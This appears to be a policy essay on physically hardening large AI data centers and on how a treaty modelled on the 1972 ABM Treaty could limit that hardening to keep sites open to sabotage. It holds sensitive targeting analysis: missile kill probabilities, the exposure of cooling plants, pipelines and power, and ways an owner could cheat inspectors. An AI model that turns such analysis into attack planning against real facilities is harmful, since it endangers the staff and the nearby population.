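In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, as a potential target. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says officials will probably spread the later phases across the country in response. They are considering building some sites underground and putting the most sensitive ones inside mountains. The redesign also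 includes interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and the project's specifics were under continuous review.

### The odds that one missile works

A textbook formula gives the chance that a single missile destroys its target:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

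R is the destructive radius, the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the target. CEP, or circular error probable, is the distance from the aim point within which half of all shots land. The formula assumes that misses scatter around the aim point in a bell curve, equally in every direction.

Hardening shrinks R, because a stronger structure can survive a closer explosion, but it doesn't change where the missile lands. The table shows the effect for a missile that typically misses by 10 meters.

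| Destructive radius | Chance that one missile works | Missiles needed for a 94% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 meters | 94% | 1 |
| 10 meters | 50% | 4 |
| 5 meters | 16% | 16 |

Each time the owner halves the destructive radius, the attacker needs four times as many missiles, assuming independent misses. A superpower can afford sixteen missiles, but firing sixteen looks much more like the start of a war than firing one does.

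The attacker can also improve its aim. The chance of success depends only on the ratio of R to CEP, so a missile that typically misses by 2.5 meters has a 94% chance of success against the strongest building in the table. Hardening may therefore protect a building only until the rival has better guidance.

Deep burial shrinks the radius within which a warhead must land to destroy a facility. If the rock above can stop even a direct hit, better aim won't help, and the attacker needs a more powerful weapon or a different target.

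The formula applies to a single small target, but an AI campus can cover hundreds or even thousands of acres (Fortune, 2026). A missile can hardly miss a campus that large but can't destroy all of it, so a planner would have to apply the formula separately to each building, substation and pumping station that the campus needs to run.

### Building underground

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver. A state seeking dominance might therefore try to bury its data centers. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. The delay would give rivals time to sabotage the site or threaten something else the state values.

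They cite no engineering study for either figure, and existing buried data centers are far smaller than a frontier AI campus. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes bunkers as an expensive niche of the industry. The Swedish internet provider Bahnhof runs one, Pionen, in the rock under Stockholm. Other operators in Europe, the United States and China have reused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. That saves much of the digging, but an old mine may lack the space and power supply for a gigawatt of chips.

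A rough calculation suggests that digging would not be the main expense. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to detect hidden AI facilities, puts a site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 2,000 square meters and 10 megawatts. Scaling that up to a gigawatt gives:

- 200,000 square meters of floor.
- 2 million cubic meters of rock to remove, if the caverns are 10 meters high.
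- $2 billion for excavation, at an assumed and deliberately high $1,000 per cubic meter.
- $6 billion if tunnels and space for cooling equipment triple the volume.

The first gigawatt of the UAE campus costs $30 billion, so on these assumptions excavation would add about a fifth. Lining the caverns and removing the heat would cost more, perhaps much more. But at the UAE's price, a ten-gigawatt project would cost $300 billion even above ground. The total that Hendrycks and colleagues give may therefore reflect the size of the project more than the price of burying it.

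The delay is probably the greater deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that if an ordinary site takes two years to build, a buried one would take six to ten, which is a very long time in an AI race. The owner would also have to guess years ahead how much space the project will need. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, xAI plans to expand its Colossus data center in Memphis from 350 megawatts to 1.5 gigawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is due to grow from 240 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts. Above ground, an owner can add more buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues think expanding a buried site tenfold would be prohibitively difficult.

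A large excavation is also hard to hide. Removing two million cubic meters of rock takes about 200,000 truckloads of 10 cubic meters each. Once the site is finished, though, a rival may struggle to tell what is inside. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers underground or disguised industrial sites a likelier way to evade an AI treaty than underwater ones, where connecting and repairing the chips would be very hard. Hiding a site undermines MAIM as much as shielding it with rock does, because a rival cannot threaten a site it hasn't found.

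Burial makes some thefts harder because a bunker has few entrances and rock weakens the electronic signals that a spy might pick up. Burial doesn't hinder hackers or bribed employees. A shielded secure room with alarms would give most of the same protection against theft at much lower cost, so the verdict on burial is "strike only".

### Heat and power remain exposed

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A one-gigawatt site must therefore get rid of about a gigawatt of heat, however deep the chips are. The owner has a few ways to remove it, and each needs something at the surface. The figures below are rough and assume that the air or river water warms by 10°C.

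| Cooling method | Flow needed for one gigawatt | What an attacker can hit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporating water | 400 liters of water a second | Cooling towers and water supply |
| Blowing air through | 80,000 cubic meters of air a second | Air intakes and exhausts |
| Pumping river or sea water | 24 cubic meters of water a second | Water intake and outlet |

Air cooling is the cooling method least suited to a bunker. Even with air moving at 10 meters a second, the intakes would need a combined opening larger than a soccer field, and so would the exhausts. Water pipes take up much less room and can run underground, but they must reach the surface somewhere.

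The owner could store the heat underground during an attack. A reservoir of a million cubic meters of water, warming by 30°C, would absorb a gigawatt for about 35 hours. That would get the site through a short outage, but the owner would have to dig an extra space half the volume of the computer halls and would still have to remove the heat eventually.

The power supply is just as exposed. Vogt and Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, note that data centers depend on local power, water and data lines that an attacker can target separately. They describe a proposed campus in rural Utah with a nine-gigawatt power station fed by its own gas pipeline. Such a pipeline may cross long stretches of empty country, and guards cannot watch every kilometer.

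Suppose a rival fires one missile at a buried hall, with a 16% chance of destroying it, and another at an exposed cooling plant, with a 94% chance. If destroying either one would halt the site, the rival has about a 95% chance of success. Burying the hall has barely reduced that chance, because the missile aimed at the cooling plant would probably halt the site on its own.

Burial shortens the halt after a strike, because the chips and saved weights survive underground and the owner can restart once cooling or power returns. Replacing pumps could take weeks, while a large transformer can take more than a year to arrive. The owner can reduce the delay by keeping spares, though further attacks can extend it.

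A cooling plant is a fairly attractive target for states that want to stop a project without destroying it. Striking it would probably kill fewer people than striking the main building and would leave more for the two governments to bargain over. But it would still be an attack with weapons on another country's territory, and the state attacked might not care much which building was hit.

### Backup power

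Most data centers have generators and batteries for blackouts. These make an attack on the grid less effective but do very little against theft. Alarms, cameras and electric locks need backup power too, but a small generator is enough for them. Generators that keep the chips running are therefore "strike only", even though the owner probably bought them for storms.

How long a site's backup power lasts matters more than whether it has any. Ten minutes of battery power may be enough for a lab to save its training run and shut down safely, but running through a long attack is much harder. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a one-gigawatt site would need about 6 million liters a day, or 200 tanker trucks carrying 30,000 liters each. A month's supply would be 180 million liters, and an inspector would almost certainly notice the tanks.

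An on-site power station that runs on piped gas needs no fuel tanks, but an attacker can hit the pipeline instead. Either way, the generators need air, exhausts and cooling, so an owner cannot simply bury them with the chips.

### Walls, roofs and truck bombs

A blast wall protects a building from an explosion on the ground beside it, such as a truck bomb, by reflecting or absorbing part of the pressure and stopping fragments. Keeping trucks farther away also helps, because peak pressure depends on the distance divided by the cube root of the explosive's weight. A bomb eight times as heavy produces the same pressure at only twice the distance, so an owner with plenty of land may do better to move the vehicle barriers outward than to build thicker walls.

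Neither measure does much against a missile that hits the roof. Truck bombs are mainly a terrorist weapon, and a superpower that wanted to disable a data center would have other means. A blast wall is "strike only" under the test, but rivals could accept it because it leaves their missiles about as effective as before. The walls add little protection against thieves, who can look for another way in.

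A reinforced roof matters more to a rival because it can keep out small drones and force an attacker to use heavier or more accurate missiles. Inspectors assessing whether a building can withstand an air attack should therefore check the roof before the walls.

Concrete is unlikely to be too expensive for a project of this size. At an assumed $1,000 per cubic meter in place:

- A wall 5 meters high and 1 meter thick around the whole planned UAE campus, which covers 26 square kilometers, would be about 20 kilometers long and cost about $100 million.
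- A roof 2 meters thick over a gigawatt's worth of floor would cost about $400 million, not counting the stronger columns needed to hold it up.

Together, these come to less than 2% of the $30 billion for the campus's first gigawatt. Reuters could not determine what the UAE's changes would cost or how long they would take. But if the arithmetic is even roughly right, cost alone will not stop owners from putting thick roofs on data centers, though it might stop them from digging bunkers.

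### Air and drone defense

Air defense destroys or diverts the weapon before it arrives. If interceptors stop half of the incoming missiles, an attacker needs five missiles instead of one for at least a 94% chance of destroying an ordinary building, where the destructive radius is 20 meters. If hardening has also cut the radius to 5 meters, interception raises the number needed from 16 to 34. As with air gaps and burial, an inspector who assessed the two measures separately would underestimate their combined effect.

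Air defense is again rated "strike only", because interceptors don't stop hackers, insiders or thieves who arrive on the ground. They could shoot down a helicopter carrying raiders, but guards and alarms can deal with raiders on the ground. The owner, or more likely the government, has to pay for radar, trained crews and a continuing supply of interceptors, which an attacker can try to use up by sending cheap drones first.

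If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about hypersonic missiles, air defense would stop weaker attackers but not a superpower, so it doesn't yet threaten MAIM much. That could change if interceptors improve, and a state might worry about a rival's air defenses well before they worked reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumors of hardening could cause fear.

Defenses against small drones, such as jammers and interceptors, are a milder case, but they are also "strike only". A jammer cuts the radio link between the drone and its pilot or disrupts its satellite navigation, though it may fail against a drone that steers itself. An owner could argue that these defenses also prevent theft, since a drone might carry a receiver to pick up signals from the building, but radio shielding stops those signals without stopping the drone.

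After the attacks on AWS, it would be hard to persuade an owner within range of hostile drones to do without anti-drone defenses. A few drones launched from a truck near the site could wreck cooling equipment, with less force than a missile and perhaps without revealing who sent them. If the defenses prevent this, a rival superpower loses one of its options between hacking and a missile strike, which is a modest but real loss.

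The hardest case is air defense that covers a data center but is there to protect something else nearby. The UAE campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack in the war. A battery that defends the base from missiles could also stop a rival's strike on a data center a few kilometers away, but no government will leave an air base or a capital undefended to keep a data center vulnerable.

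Building data centers far from other defended sites solves much of this problem. The remote sites that Hendrycks and colleagues favor have no neighbors whose air defenses would cover them, so an air defense battery beside one would be there to protect the data center. Cheap energy is already drawing American owners to remote areas. Vogt and Kollars report that 67% of new US facilities are planned for rural areas. Distance would not help with a national missile shield, which would protect every data center in the country.

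### Spreading a project over several sites

An owner can spread a project across several sites instead of protecting one. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urges governments to prioritize geographic dispersion when defending data centers. Dispersion forces a rival to find and hit more sites. If a project has ten sites and can continue at any that survives, a rival with an independent 94% chance of destroying each site has only about a 54% chance of stopping the project. Ten strikes across a country would also be far more likely to start a war than one.

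Each extra site needs its own power connection, guards, secure rooms and trained staff, so the owner loses some of the savings of building at scale. But Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that splitting a training run between sites avoids having to find 10 gigawatts of power in one place. Microsoft, Google and others are building linked gigawatt-scale data centers that could share a run. A company might therefore spread out its computers to get enough electricity and end up with a project that is much harder to bomb.

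Dispersal can make a project harder to stop, because a rival may have to disable every site, but it also helps thieves, who need to succeed at only one. Each added site gives them more employees to recruit and more doors and cables to target. A thief with an independent 5% chance of success at each of ten sites would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

More sites often mean more copies of the weights too, because of how distant sites train a model together. In ordinary training, the chips exchange data constantly over very fast links. A method called DiLoCo, which *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes, greatly reduces this traffic:

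1. Each site starts with its own copy of the weights.
2. It trains that copy on its own data for a set number of steps.
3. It works out how much each weight has changed and shares the changes with the other sites.
4. The sites average the changes, update the weights and start again.

Each site in such a run holds weights worth stealing. An owner could split the model so that no site had all of it, but the sites would then have to exchange data during every step, which DiLoCo avoids. The verdict for dispersal is "strike only", with a note that it increases the risk of theft.

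### One building or many

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires each weight enclave to be in a single facility, with no direct network links to other enclaves. This rule is meant to prevent theft, but it also keeps a large training run in one place, where a rival can hit it.

Companies already have reason to want an exception. Google DeepMind has trained models across more than one data center campus, according to Epoch AI. A newer version of DiLoCo, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), needs much less bandwidth. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes a test in which a model with 12 billion weights trained across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The run used 236 times less bandwidth than conventional distributed training and matched the quality of single-site training.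 If a data center failed, the run lost only that site's work since the last exchange.

That last result matters most for MAIM. If a missile destroyed one of four equal sites, the other three could continue at roughly three-quarters speed. But the test model's 12 billion weights are few for a frontier model, and the test doesn't show that a much larger run would work as well. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. The largest runs may therefore still depend on a few sites for the next few years.

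The output cap would severely limit training across distant sites, because a full update has one number for every weight and is therefore about as large as the model. At two bytes per weight, a full update to the 12-billion-weight model takes up 24 gigabytes. The links in the test could send that in 40 to 95 seconds, but RAND's example cap of 100 gigabytes a year would allow only four such updates a year. For a 2-terabyte model, sending a single update would take 20 years, as long as stealing the model.

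Compressing each update of the larger model to a hundredth of its size would help, but the cap would still allow only five a year, which is far too few. Raising the cap would let more updates out, but it would let the weights out just as easily. The updates are also sensitive, because a thief who already had a copy of the model could use them to keep it current.

Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could instead exchange encrypted drives once a day during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. If ten sites each sent out one drive a day for 100 days, couriers would carry 1,000 drives. The lab would depend on its encryption keys to protect every one of them, and a rival could disrupt the training run by delaying the couriers.

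The draft leaves open whether labs could secure long-distance network links against a state. If they could, Thiergart and colleagues might relax the rule, and labs could spread a run over several sites without losing the rating. MAIM's proponents would then lose a theft protection that happens to keep projects easy to strike.

Even under the present rule, a single strike might not stop a project. A lab may have several enclaves, and it could regularly send encrypted copies of the weights by drive to a second one that normally does other work. If a missile destroyed the first site, the lab could resume training at the second and lose only the progress made since the last copy. An inspector therefore has to count every enclave large enough to take over the run, including those with no network connection to the first site.

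## Where an agreed dividing line could fall

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay open to attack by limiting their defenses against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. Each expected that if one side built more defenses, the other would build more missiles to get through them. The treaty lasted almost 30 years, and for much of that time the two governments argued about what it covered. Negotiators trying to limit the hardening of data centers would face many of the same arguments.

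### What the ABM Treaty limited

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend two areas each, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each area. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area each, the capital for the Soviet Union and a silo field for the United States. The treaty also banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, and launchers that could reload quickly.

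Each country could check many of these limits by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outward, because a large radar deep inside could also help direct interceptors. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, dealt with doubtful cases. Either country could leave the treaty with six months' notice.

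Other rules depended on a system's purpose or capabilities. A missile counted as an ABM interceptor if its owner had built it "for an ABM role" or tested it "in an ABM mode". Neither country could give its other defenses, such as those against aircraft, the ability to stop strategic (long-range nuclear) missiles. But the negotiators did not define a strategic missile or a test in an ABM mode, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2000 report *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. The two governments agreed on a definition of such tests in 1978, but its details were still secret when the report came out.

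### The dispute over theater missiles

These gaps caused trouble in the 1990s. After Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia during the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted better defenses against theater missiles, which have shorter ranges than strategic ones. The treaty did not limit such defenses, but a good theater defense might also stop some strategic missiles.

Range no longer separated strategic missiles from theater missiles either. In 1972 the two countries had counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of 1,400 kilometers as strategic, but by the 1990s China had a theater missile that could fly 3,500 kilometers.

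Talks on a dividing line began in 1993, and the negotiators signed the result in September 1997:

| | First US proposal | Russian reply | 1997 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to judge a defense | By what it has done in tests | By what it might be able to do | Mostly by its tests |
| Top speed of test targets | 5 km/s | 3 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Longest range of test targets | No limit | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
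| Top speed of interceptors | No limit | 3 km/s | No limit, but stricter rules above 3 km/s |

Both sides had particular weapons in mind. The US Army's planned interceptor flew at about 2.8 kilometers a second, just under the limit Russia wanted, but the Navy's options flew at 4 to 4.8. Strategic missiles reach at least 7 kilometers a second, so a limit of 5 kilometers a second on targets still allowed practice against the Chinese missile.

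Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), interceptors with speeds of up to 3 kilometers a second automatically complied with the treaty if their test targets stayed within set limits. A companion statement set the same target limits for faster interceptors and banned any based in space. Each country would decide for itself whether its faster interceptors complied with the rest of the treaty, though the Congressional Research Service reported that some Russian observers thought both countries had to agree.

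Critics in the US Congress feared that the government would hold back good defenses just to avoid arguments with Moscow. As of April 2000, President Clinton had still not sent the statements to the Senate, and they never took effect.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American spy satellite found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and pointed northeast, according to the 1985 press report *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. Its location and direction, both visible from above, each broke the rule on early-warning radars.

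Builders had already been at work on the Soviet radar for several years when it was discovered. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* blamed clouds and the long Arctic night for the delay. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that a Swedish company, Space Media Network, had released a satellite photo that appeared to confirm the American charge, so the evidence no longer came only from American spies.

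Soviet officials said that the radar tracked objects in space, which would have exempted it from the rule. But in an internal note from December 1986, published by George Washington University, the official Vitaly Katayev conceded that it violated the treaty because its antenna faced inward.

The matter still took years to settle. A review of the treaty ended in 1988 with the Soviets refusing to dismantle the radar, and the United States said new nuclear arms agreements would be impossible until they did (the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). That July, Powell told President Reagan that his advisers disagreed about whether to declare a "material breach" (*Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*). At one point, the Soviets offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years (the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin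 Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*).

The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that in October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted an "open violation" and compared the radar in size to the Egyptian pyramids. The newspaper's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that dismantling began in the spring of 1990. That was almost seven years after the satellite found the site.

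The rule on radars worked in one respect, because the United States could show a violation from a radar's location and direction without proving what the Soviets intended. But seven years is far too slow for an AI race. The radar was also unfinished when work stopped in 1988, whereas a hardened data center might be training a model within a couple of years.

### Why the treaty ended

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. He argued that the treaty kept the country from defending itself against missiles from terrorists and "rogue states", and described relations with Russia as much more hopeful than before (the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* includes the speech and the formal notice). The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002. Russia responded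 the next day by leaving START II, a treaty to reduce nuclear weapons (Acronym Institute, *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II*, 2002).

The official reason for ending an agreement between two superpowers was the danger from attackers who had never signed it. An agreement on data centers would face this problem from the start, because drones are already hitting data centers in wars unrelated to AI dominance.

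### Five ways to draw the line

Two states could distinguish theft protection from hardening by the owner's stated purpose, a list of measures, measurable limits, whether a rival could still disable the site, or the kind of attacker the site can withstand.

| Dividing line | Allows strong theft protection? | Can a rival check it from outside? | Easiest way around it | Time needed to cross it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
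| Stated purpose | Yes | No | Call every measure theft protection | None |
| List of measures | Yes, if the list includes it | Partly | Use something new, or combine permitted measures | Days to years |
| Measurable limits | Yes | Mostly, for the outside of buildings | Stay just below the limit and prepare to exceed it | Days for air defense, months for a roof, years for a bunker |
| Outcome | Yes | Partly | Hide spare parts or a second site | Days |
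| Attacker | Only against weaker thieves | No | Claim to fear only terrorists | About six months, if the SL5 project succeeds |

Stated purpose is the weakest of these dividing lines. The Soviet Union gave an innocent explanation for a radar it knew to be illegal, and a data center owner would often have an honest explanation for building a bunker, since bunkers do stop some thieves.

A list is easy to write and gives owners certainty. It can permit output caps and secure rooms and prohibit bunkers. But lists go out of date. In 1997 the negotiators tried to allow for this by banning space-based defenses that used missiles or "other physical principles", such as lasers. A list also doesn't account for the combined effect of the measures it permits.

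### Limits on roofs, blast and air defense

Measurable limits work best where an owner needs a long time to exceed them. Suppose an agreement allows half a meter of concrete over the computer halls, and the owner of a gigawatt site with 200,000 square meters of floor wants two meters. The owner would have to pour another 300,000 cubic meters, or 30,000 truckloads of 10 cubic meters each. At 2,000 cubic meters a day, this would take five months, and satellite images would show the trucks.

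The extra concrete would weigh about 3.6 tonnes per square meter, far more than an ordinary building can carry, so an owner who planned to add it later would need much stronger columns from the start. Under the Russian position on missile defense, a building with such columns and a thin roof would already break the agreement, because it could so easily be fortified. The first American position would allow the building because its roof is still thin. The Russian position makes more sense for data centers, so the agreement should limit the strength of the columns too.

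A limit on a building's blast rating, the highest pressure it can survive, could separate terrorist bombs from missiles fairly well. Two tonnes of explosive in a truck 100 meters away produce a little under 20 kilopascals, or roughly twice that where the wave reflects off a wall. A missile carrying 250 kilograms of explosive produces more than 250 kilopascals at 10 meters. A limit of 50 kilopascals would let an owner protect a building from the truck but not from the missile. However, nobody can see a blast rating from space.

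A minimum distance between data centers and air defense units is easy to check but easy to break, because many launchers and radars travel on trucks. A unit several hundred kilometers away could arrive overnight. The ABM Treaty dealt with this by banning mobile launchers, but no army would accept such a ban on its ordinary air defenses today. The distance would also have to grow as interceptors gained range.

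### Keeping the site possible to disable

The states could instead let owners build what they liked, as long as a rival could still disable the site by agreed means. They could use a hypothetical missile as the standard, to avoid revealing how good their own missiles are. The 1997 limits on test targets served a similar purpose by standing in for the missiles that a theater defense could prepare to stop.

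Suppose the standard missile typically misses by 10 meters and destroys a cooling plant if it lands within 20. The rule is that one such missile for each cooling plant must have at least a 90% chance of halting the site for 30 days. An ordinary site with one cooling plant passes, at 94%. Several changes would make it fail:

- With a second plant able to carry the full load, a rival has to destroy both, and the chance falls to 88%.
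- With interceptors that stop half of all missiles, the chance falls to 47%.
- Even interceptors that stop only one missile in 20 reduce it to 89%.
- With enough spare pumps to restart in a week, the missile still works 94% of the time, but the halt is too short.

A threshold of 80% would allow the second cooling plant and the weak interceptors, so a small change in the number matters a great deal to owners. An outcome rule has the advantage of catching combinations of measures that look harmless separately.

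To apply the dividing line, though, the owner has to show a rival where the site's weak points are. Because terrorists could also use these details, the two governments would probably keep them secret, as they did with the 1978 definition of ABM tests. An owner could cheat by storing pumps elsewhere under another company's name.

### Security against terrorists but not superpowers

An agreement that drew the line by type of attacker would let labs keep out terrorists, criminals and disloyal employees, but not a superpower's intelligence service. Hendrycks and colleagues want roughly this level of security, while Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to stop a superpower as well.

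Hendrycks and colleagues call superpower-proof security implausible mainly because of its effect on staff. They write that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing all these people would drive talent abroad, and the company would have to move its remaining staff to an isolated place. Hendrycks and colleagues also consider theft by a superpower less dangerous than publication of the weights. If someone publishes the weights of a model that can help make biological weapons, every terrorist group can have a copy permanently, and such groups are far more likely than a government to use the model for that purpose.

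Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a future lab that is close to automating AI research completely. They expect such a lab to get more value from using its models internally than from selling access to them, so it would lose less than a lab today by cutting the models off from the outside world. They want labs to prepare so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but they don't ask labs to work under it now. Security officials at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though they do not necessarily endorse it.

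Both groups accept that this level of security would take years to build, but they disagree about how bad it would be for a superpower to have a copy. Neither rival has much reason to attack if a stolen copy keeps them level, but the theft could decide the race if it lets the thief automate its own research.

"Implausible" was probably a fair judgment in 2025, but it is a risky assumption for 2029, when the SL5 project hopes to have labs ready and AI may be doing much of the defensive work. The point about staff is harder to answer, because the SL5 draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough.

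Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that such security would raise the risk of escalation, and the SL5 project's timetable supports them. Wildeford and Delaney criticize MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. An anonymous commenter under the article defends MAIM and gives thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line, a development that rivals would not tolerate. Thiergart and colleagues expect labs to need SL5 at that same point. A rival would therefore see a lab closing itself off just as its research became most threatening, and might have only months to decide whether to attack.

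A line based on which attackers a lab can keep out is also impractical, because nobody can measure this. A lab can't know whether the best foreign hackers could get in, and a rival whose hackers have succeeded won't tell the lab, because the lab would then fix the weakness.

Negotiators could avoid much of this dispute by letting labs protect the weights as well as they can and limiting only the defenses for the building, power and cooling. Labs could then pursue SL5 against theft, and a rival could still halt the site, but the rival would probably lose the option of covert tampering.

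### A draft schedule for one site

The schedule below is illustrative, and all its thresholds are invented. It covers a single one-gigawatt training site in a remote area and is meant to preserve two ways of halting it: an open cyberattack on the cooling and power controls, and a missile strike on the cooling plant.

| Subject | Permitted | Notifiable 90 days ahead | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
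| Encryption, output caps, secure rooms, searches and vetting | Without limit | None | None |
| Air gaps and code checks | Around the weights, training and research systems | None | Around the cooling and power controls |
| Concrete over computer halls | Up to 0.5 meters | 0.5 to 1 meter | Over 1 meter, or halls underground |
| Blast rating | Up to 50 kilopascals | 50 to 100 kilopascals | Over 100 kilopascals |
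| Cooling plant | On the surface, under open netting | Spares for more than a tenth of the pumps | Underground, under concrete, or duplicated |
| Generator fuel | Up to 1 day | 1 to 3 days | Over 3 days |
| Guards | Up to 100, with rifles | More than 100 | Anti-aircraft missiles |
| Drone defense | Jammers and nets | Interceptors with a reach of up to 5 kilometers | Interceptors with a longer reach |
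| Missile defense within 50 kilometers | Units already there to protect something else | Temporary units during a war with another country | New permanent units |
| Backup sites able to resume training | One | Each further site | None |

The notifiable column has a precedent in American practice under the ABM Treaty. In 1972 a Pentagon official, John Foster, suggested that tests of non-ABM defenses use targets no faster than 2 kilometers a second and intercept them no higher than 40 kilometers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States treated a test beyond these limits as needing further review, not as a violation.

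Suppose drones attack a site in a neighboring country and the owner wants a roof 0.8 meters thick. The owner sends drawings of the roof and columns to a joint commission 90 days before work starts. The rival can ask questions and request a visit but cannot veto the roof, because few governments would let a rival decide how they protect their citizens from drones. If the columns could carry two meters of concrete, the rival has a strong reason to object.

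Each notice should also trigger the outcome test, with the 90% threshold and 30-day halt described earlier. Otherwise an owner could make a series of small permitted changes, such as extra pumps, a few more guards and a slightly thicker roof, until the missile would no longer work against the site.

The entry on cooling and power controls is the weakest. The owner would have to leave them open to skilled hackers, including criminals, and the rival could hardly check that they were still open without breaking in. If the rival reported a way in, the owner would be expected to fix it. Two governments might agree to drop this entry and rely on missiles, but then they would have no agreed step between a diplomatic protest and an act of war.

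Governments would also want to protect some AI systems, especially military ones, from any attack. The ABM Treaty allowed each country one defended area, and an AI agreement could allow each country one hardened site with a limit on its power supply. A 10-megawatt site would have a hundredth of the power of the site in the schedule. It could run military systems but would be far behind in a race to train the largest models. The exception would become dangerous if a site that small could do important AI research.

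### What satellites could confirm

By the mid-1980s, photographic satellites could detect objects about four inches across and identify objects about four feet across, according to the Los Angeles Times. That is enough to find a cooling tower, a fuel tank or a missile launcher, but not to see what is inside a wall. The newspaper described two cruise missiles that looked identical from above, although one could fly 300 miles with a conventional warhead and the other 3,000 miles with a nuclear one. Two data centers with different roofs could look just as similar once they were built.

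| What to check | From a satellite | On a visit outside the secure rooms | On a visit inside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halls and cooling plant above ground | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Thickness of the roof | Only during construction | Yes, by drilling out a sample | Not needed |
| Strength of columns and walls | No | Partly, from drawings and scans | Yes |
| Fuel | Size of visible tanks | Yes | Not needed |
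| Air defense units | Yes, unless hidden | Yes | Not needed |
| Spare pumps | No | Yes, if stored on site | Not needed |
| Whether cooling controls are outside the air gap | No | Partly, by tracing cables | Yes |
| Number of encryption keys and copies of the weights | No | No | Only with very deep access |

A rival can use satellites to see a hole being dug or a roof being poured, but if it misses the construction, it may never learn how thick the roof is. The agreement should therefore require notice before any large building work and require the site to stay uncovered until a satellite has passed over in clear weather.

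The agreement would also need a rule against concealment like the one in the ABM Treaty. Such a rule conflicts with the camouflage that Russia is considering for its data centers, and owners who fear drones have good reason to want camouflage. The schedule's open netting is a compromise, because it can catch a small drone without hiding the pumps below.

### Inspectors who might be spies

The Soviet Union denounced inspections of suspicious sites as espionage, and AI labs would worry about spying too. A visitor who can examine a lab's networks can also learn its research secrets or leave a device behind. This is a good reason to choose limits that inspectors can check without entering the secure rooms or talking to researchers, for example by drilling a sample from a roof or counting pumps.

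The host could reduce the risk further by choosing the route, escorting and searching the visitors, and having each side test the other's equipment. The visitors would still learn exactly where to strike the cooling plant. That is acceptable under MAIM, because the rival is supposed to know how to stop the project, but the host would have to trust the rival to keep the information from terrorists.

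Inspectors can vouch for a site only while they are there, so an owner could move spare pumps out before a visit and back in afterward. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras to check that AI chips stay where their owners say they are, and similar cameras could monitor a pump house between visits. The pump house is outside the weight enclave, so its video would not count toward the output cap.

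Copies of the weights and keys are the hardest to check, because counting them would require giving the rival's inspectors access to the systems that the lab most wants to protect. The schedule therefore limits backup sites, which are large and use a lot of power, rather than encrypted files. An owner could still prepare an undeclared site to take over the training run, but a data center is harder to hide than a drive storing the weights.

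### A rival may prefer to steal

Wildeford and Delaney of IAPS point out that China could very likely steal an American model and use it to stay competitive. It would then have less reason to attack a data center. The commenter who defends MAIM partly agrees, saying that theft is arguably a form of maiming. An agreement that permits strong theft protection would take away the option of stealing.

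This is a serious objection to SL5 security, but theft is a poorer substitute for sabotage than it looks. Stealing a model does not stop a project that is about to lose control of its AI, and it may give the thief a copy of the same dangerous system. It also helps only a rival with enough chips to use the model. If AI research is speeding up, a month-old copy may soon be out of date, so the thief would have to keep stealing.

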